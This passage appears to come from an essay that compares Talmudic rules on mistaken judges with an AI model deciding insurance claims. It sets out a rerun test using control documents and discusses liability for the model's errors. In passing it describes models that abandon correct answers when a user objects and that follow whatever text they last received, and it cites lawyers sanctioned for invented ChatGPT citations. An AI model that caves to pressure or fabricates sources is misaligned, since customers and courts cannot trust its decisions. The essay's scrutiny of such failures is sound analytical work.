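The test is unnecessary for the 60 decisions that contradict the policy, because the policy binds the insurer whatever the model's output would have been. It could matter for some of the 90. Suppose an ombudsman, an official who settles customers' disputes, once published a reasoned decision that a slow leak is "sudden" if the owner could not have seen it. The insurer never gave the model this decision, and the model refused such a claim. A reviewer could proceed as follows:

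1. Restore the version of the model that decided the claim, with the same instructions and documents.
2. Run the claim 100 times with nothing added, since a model can give different answers to the same question.
3. Run it 100 times with the ombudsman's decision in the file.
4. Run it 100 times with an irrelevant text in the same place, such as a decision of equal length about stolen bicycles.

Suppose the model pays the claim in 18 runs with nothing added, in 81 with the decision about leaks added, and in 22 with the decision about bicycles added. The gap between 81 and 22 is far too large to be chance, so the content of the missing source probably changed the result. On the Rosh's test, the refusal is void. But if the decision about bicycles had led to 75 payments, the reviewer would have learned mainly that any extra document changes the result.

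If 30 of the 90 decisions changed in this way, the Rosh's rule would reverse 90 of the 150 mistakes and leave 60 in place. Under Maimonides' narrower definition of explicit law, those 30 would probably remain weighing errors.

The knowledge test reruns the system with different legal material. This resembles the explanation that the Court of Justice suggested for credit scores, which shows how the result would have changed if the customer's data had been different. An insurer may not want customers to experiment with its model, but a court or regulator could run the test instead, much as it examines trade secrets under the ruling.

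The Rosh also requires that the source "seem right" to the judge, a requirement that is harder to reproduce in an AI system. A language model may abandon a correct answer just because a user objects, as a timid judge may give in to a famous rabbi. The reviewer should therefore include the ombudsman's decision in the file from the start, without mentioning a complaint.

Even so, an official-looking text about leaks might change the output however bad its reasoning, and the runs with the bicycle text would not detect this. The reviewer could add runs with an invented decision about leaks that relies on an obviously bad argument, and insert similar texts into some of the 850 claims that the model decided correctly. If many of those answers changed too, the test would show that the model follows whatever text it last received, not that the original refusal was caused by missing knowledge.

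The test also assumes that the model lacked the source. A model may have processed the ombudsman's decision during training without using it in this case, and the company may be unable to tell whether this happened. A human judge can also forget something he once read, but he can recognise it when someone shows it to him.

The reviewer should not simply tell the model how human examiners usually decide. If the model then followed them, every weighing error would count as an explicit-law error. The Rosh's test concerns a source whose reasoning the judge can assess, and a statistic about other people's decisions gives no reasoning to assess.

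The runs with nothing added may reveal a kind of mistake the Talmud does not discuss. If the model pays the claim in 45 runs out of 100, the customer lost largely by chance. The model did not consistently follow either reading of the policy, so there is no settled opinion to which the Rosh's test could be applied. A human examiner should decide such a claim from the beginning.

### Where the analogy fails

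The division into 60 and 90 assumes that people can tell the policy's text from interpretation of it. Zerahiah ha-Levi's demand for proof beyond doubt might reduce the 60, while Karo's addition of the codifiers would increase it if the insurer's internal manual counted as a code.

The insurer writes both the policy and the manual, so it can influence which mistakes a reviewer must reverse and could protect its refusals with vague wording. Courts in many legal systems partly prevent this by interpreting an unclear clause against the company that drafted it. A reviewer who did the same might classify some of the 50 refusals as breaches of the policy.

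The case for letting a mistaken decision stand is weaker when an AI system repeats the mistake. A judge with an unusual opinion about leaks affects only the litigants who come before him, whereas a model applies its reading to every customer. The 90 weighing errors might be one mistake that the system made 90 times. The winner's old objection, that the judge has merely changed his mind, is stronger for a neighbour who won one lawsuit than for a company that won 50 disputes through a system it chose.

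A model can also change the practice against which reviewers judge it. If the model eventually decides most claims, its reading becomes the prevailing practice in Rashi's sense, and human examiners who follow the old reading are then in error, even if nobody has argued that the new one is better. To keep an independent standard, the insurer would have to give some claims to examiners who do not see the model's answers.

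Rehearing a case in a Jewish court takes up the time of the judges and both parties. Running 1,000 claims through an AI system again may take little time or money, which removes one practical reason for tolerating mistakes. After one successful complaint, the insurer could check every similar decision without waiting for other customers to complain. But easy reruns would also let a customer or the insurer keep trying until random variation produced the answer they wanted. The reviewer should therefore decide before starting how many runs to do and what result counts as a change.

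### Who pays in the judge's place

Both schools sometimes make the judge pay for misjudging between opinions. An AI model has no property, so someone else has to pay. The main candidates are the company that uses the model, the developer that supplied it, and the employee who approved its decision.

A US court ordered lawyers to pay $23,000 in legal fees and $6,000 in sanctions for filing eleven documents with invented or mistaken citations from ChatGPT. Grossman asks whether Jewish law would also make someone who relied carelessly on such a system pay an opponent's costs.

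He compares this with the case of a peddler who sold a woman the wrong leavening agent and ruined her cakes for a wedding. The Maharsham, a later authority, argued in that case that a seller's duty of care makes such a mistake almost deliberate. Tzvi Shpitz, a contemporary rabbinical judge, reasoned similarly about a shopkeeper who supplied sugar instead of salt.

Grossman concludes that, on these views, recklessly relying on a system known to invent answers would probably create liability for indirect damage (*garmi*). He warns that the rules are complex and disputed. His conclusion concerns litigants and lawyers, so it applies to an insurer only by extension.

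The insurer is the best substitute for the judge because it chose the model, gave it authority over claims and can check its work. An insurer that automates its claims to save money does not need the protection that the sages gave judges to encourage them to serve. A regulator's approval should not exempt the insurer from paying. If it worked like the exilarch's licence, it would shift the cost of errors in weighing opinions to customers under the Rosh's rule.

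The developer's position is closer to the peddler's. If the developer sold the model as suitable for deciding insurance claims without testing it for that purpose, the insurer would have a reasonable claim against the developer. The customer should not have to wait while the two companies argue, since he dealt only with the insurer.

An employee who must approve hundreds of the model's decisions a day resembles the judges whom a community forced to serve. Under Isserles' rule for those judges, the employee would owe the customer nothing for the original refusal, but would have to withdraw it once someone pointed out the mistake. This rule is fair only if the insurer gives the employee the power to overrule the model.
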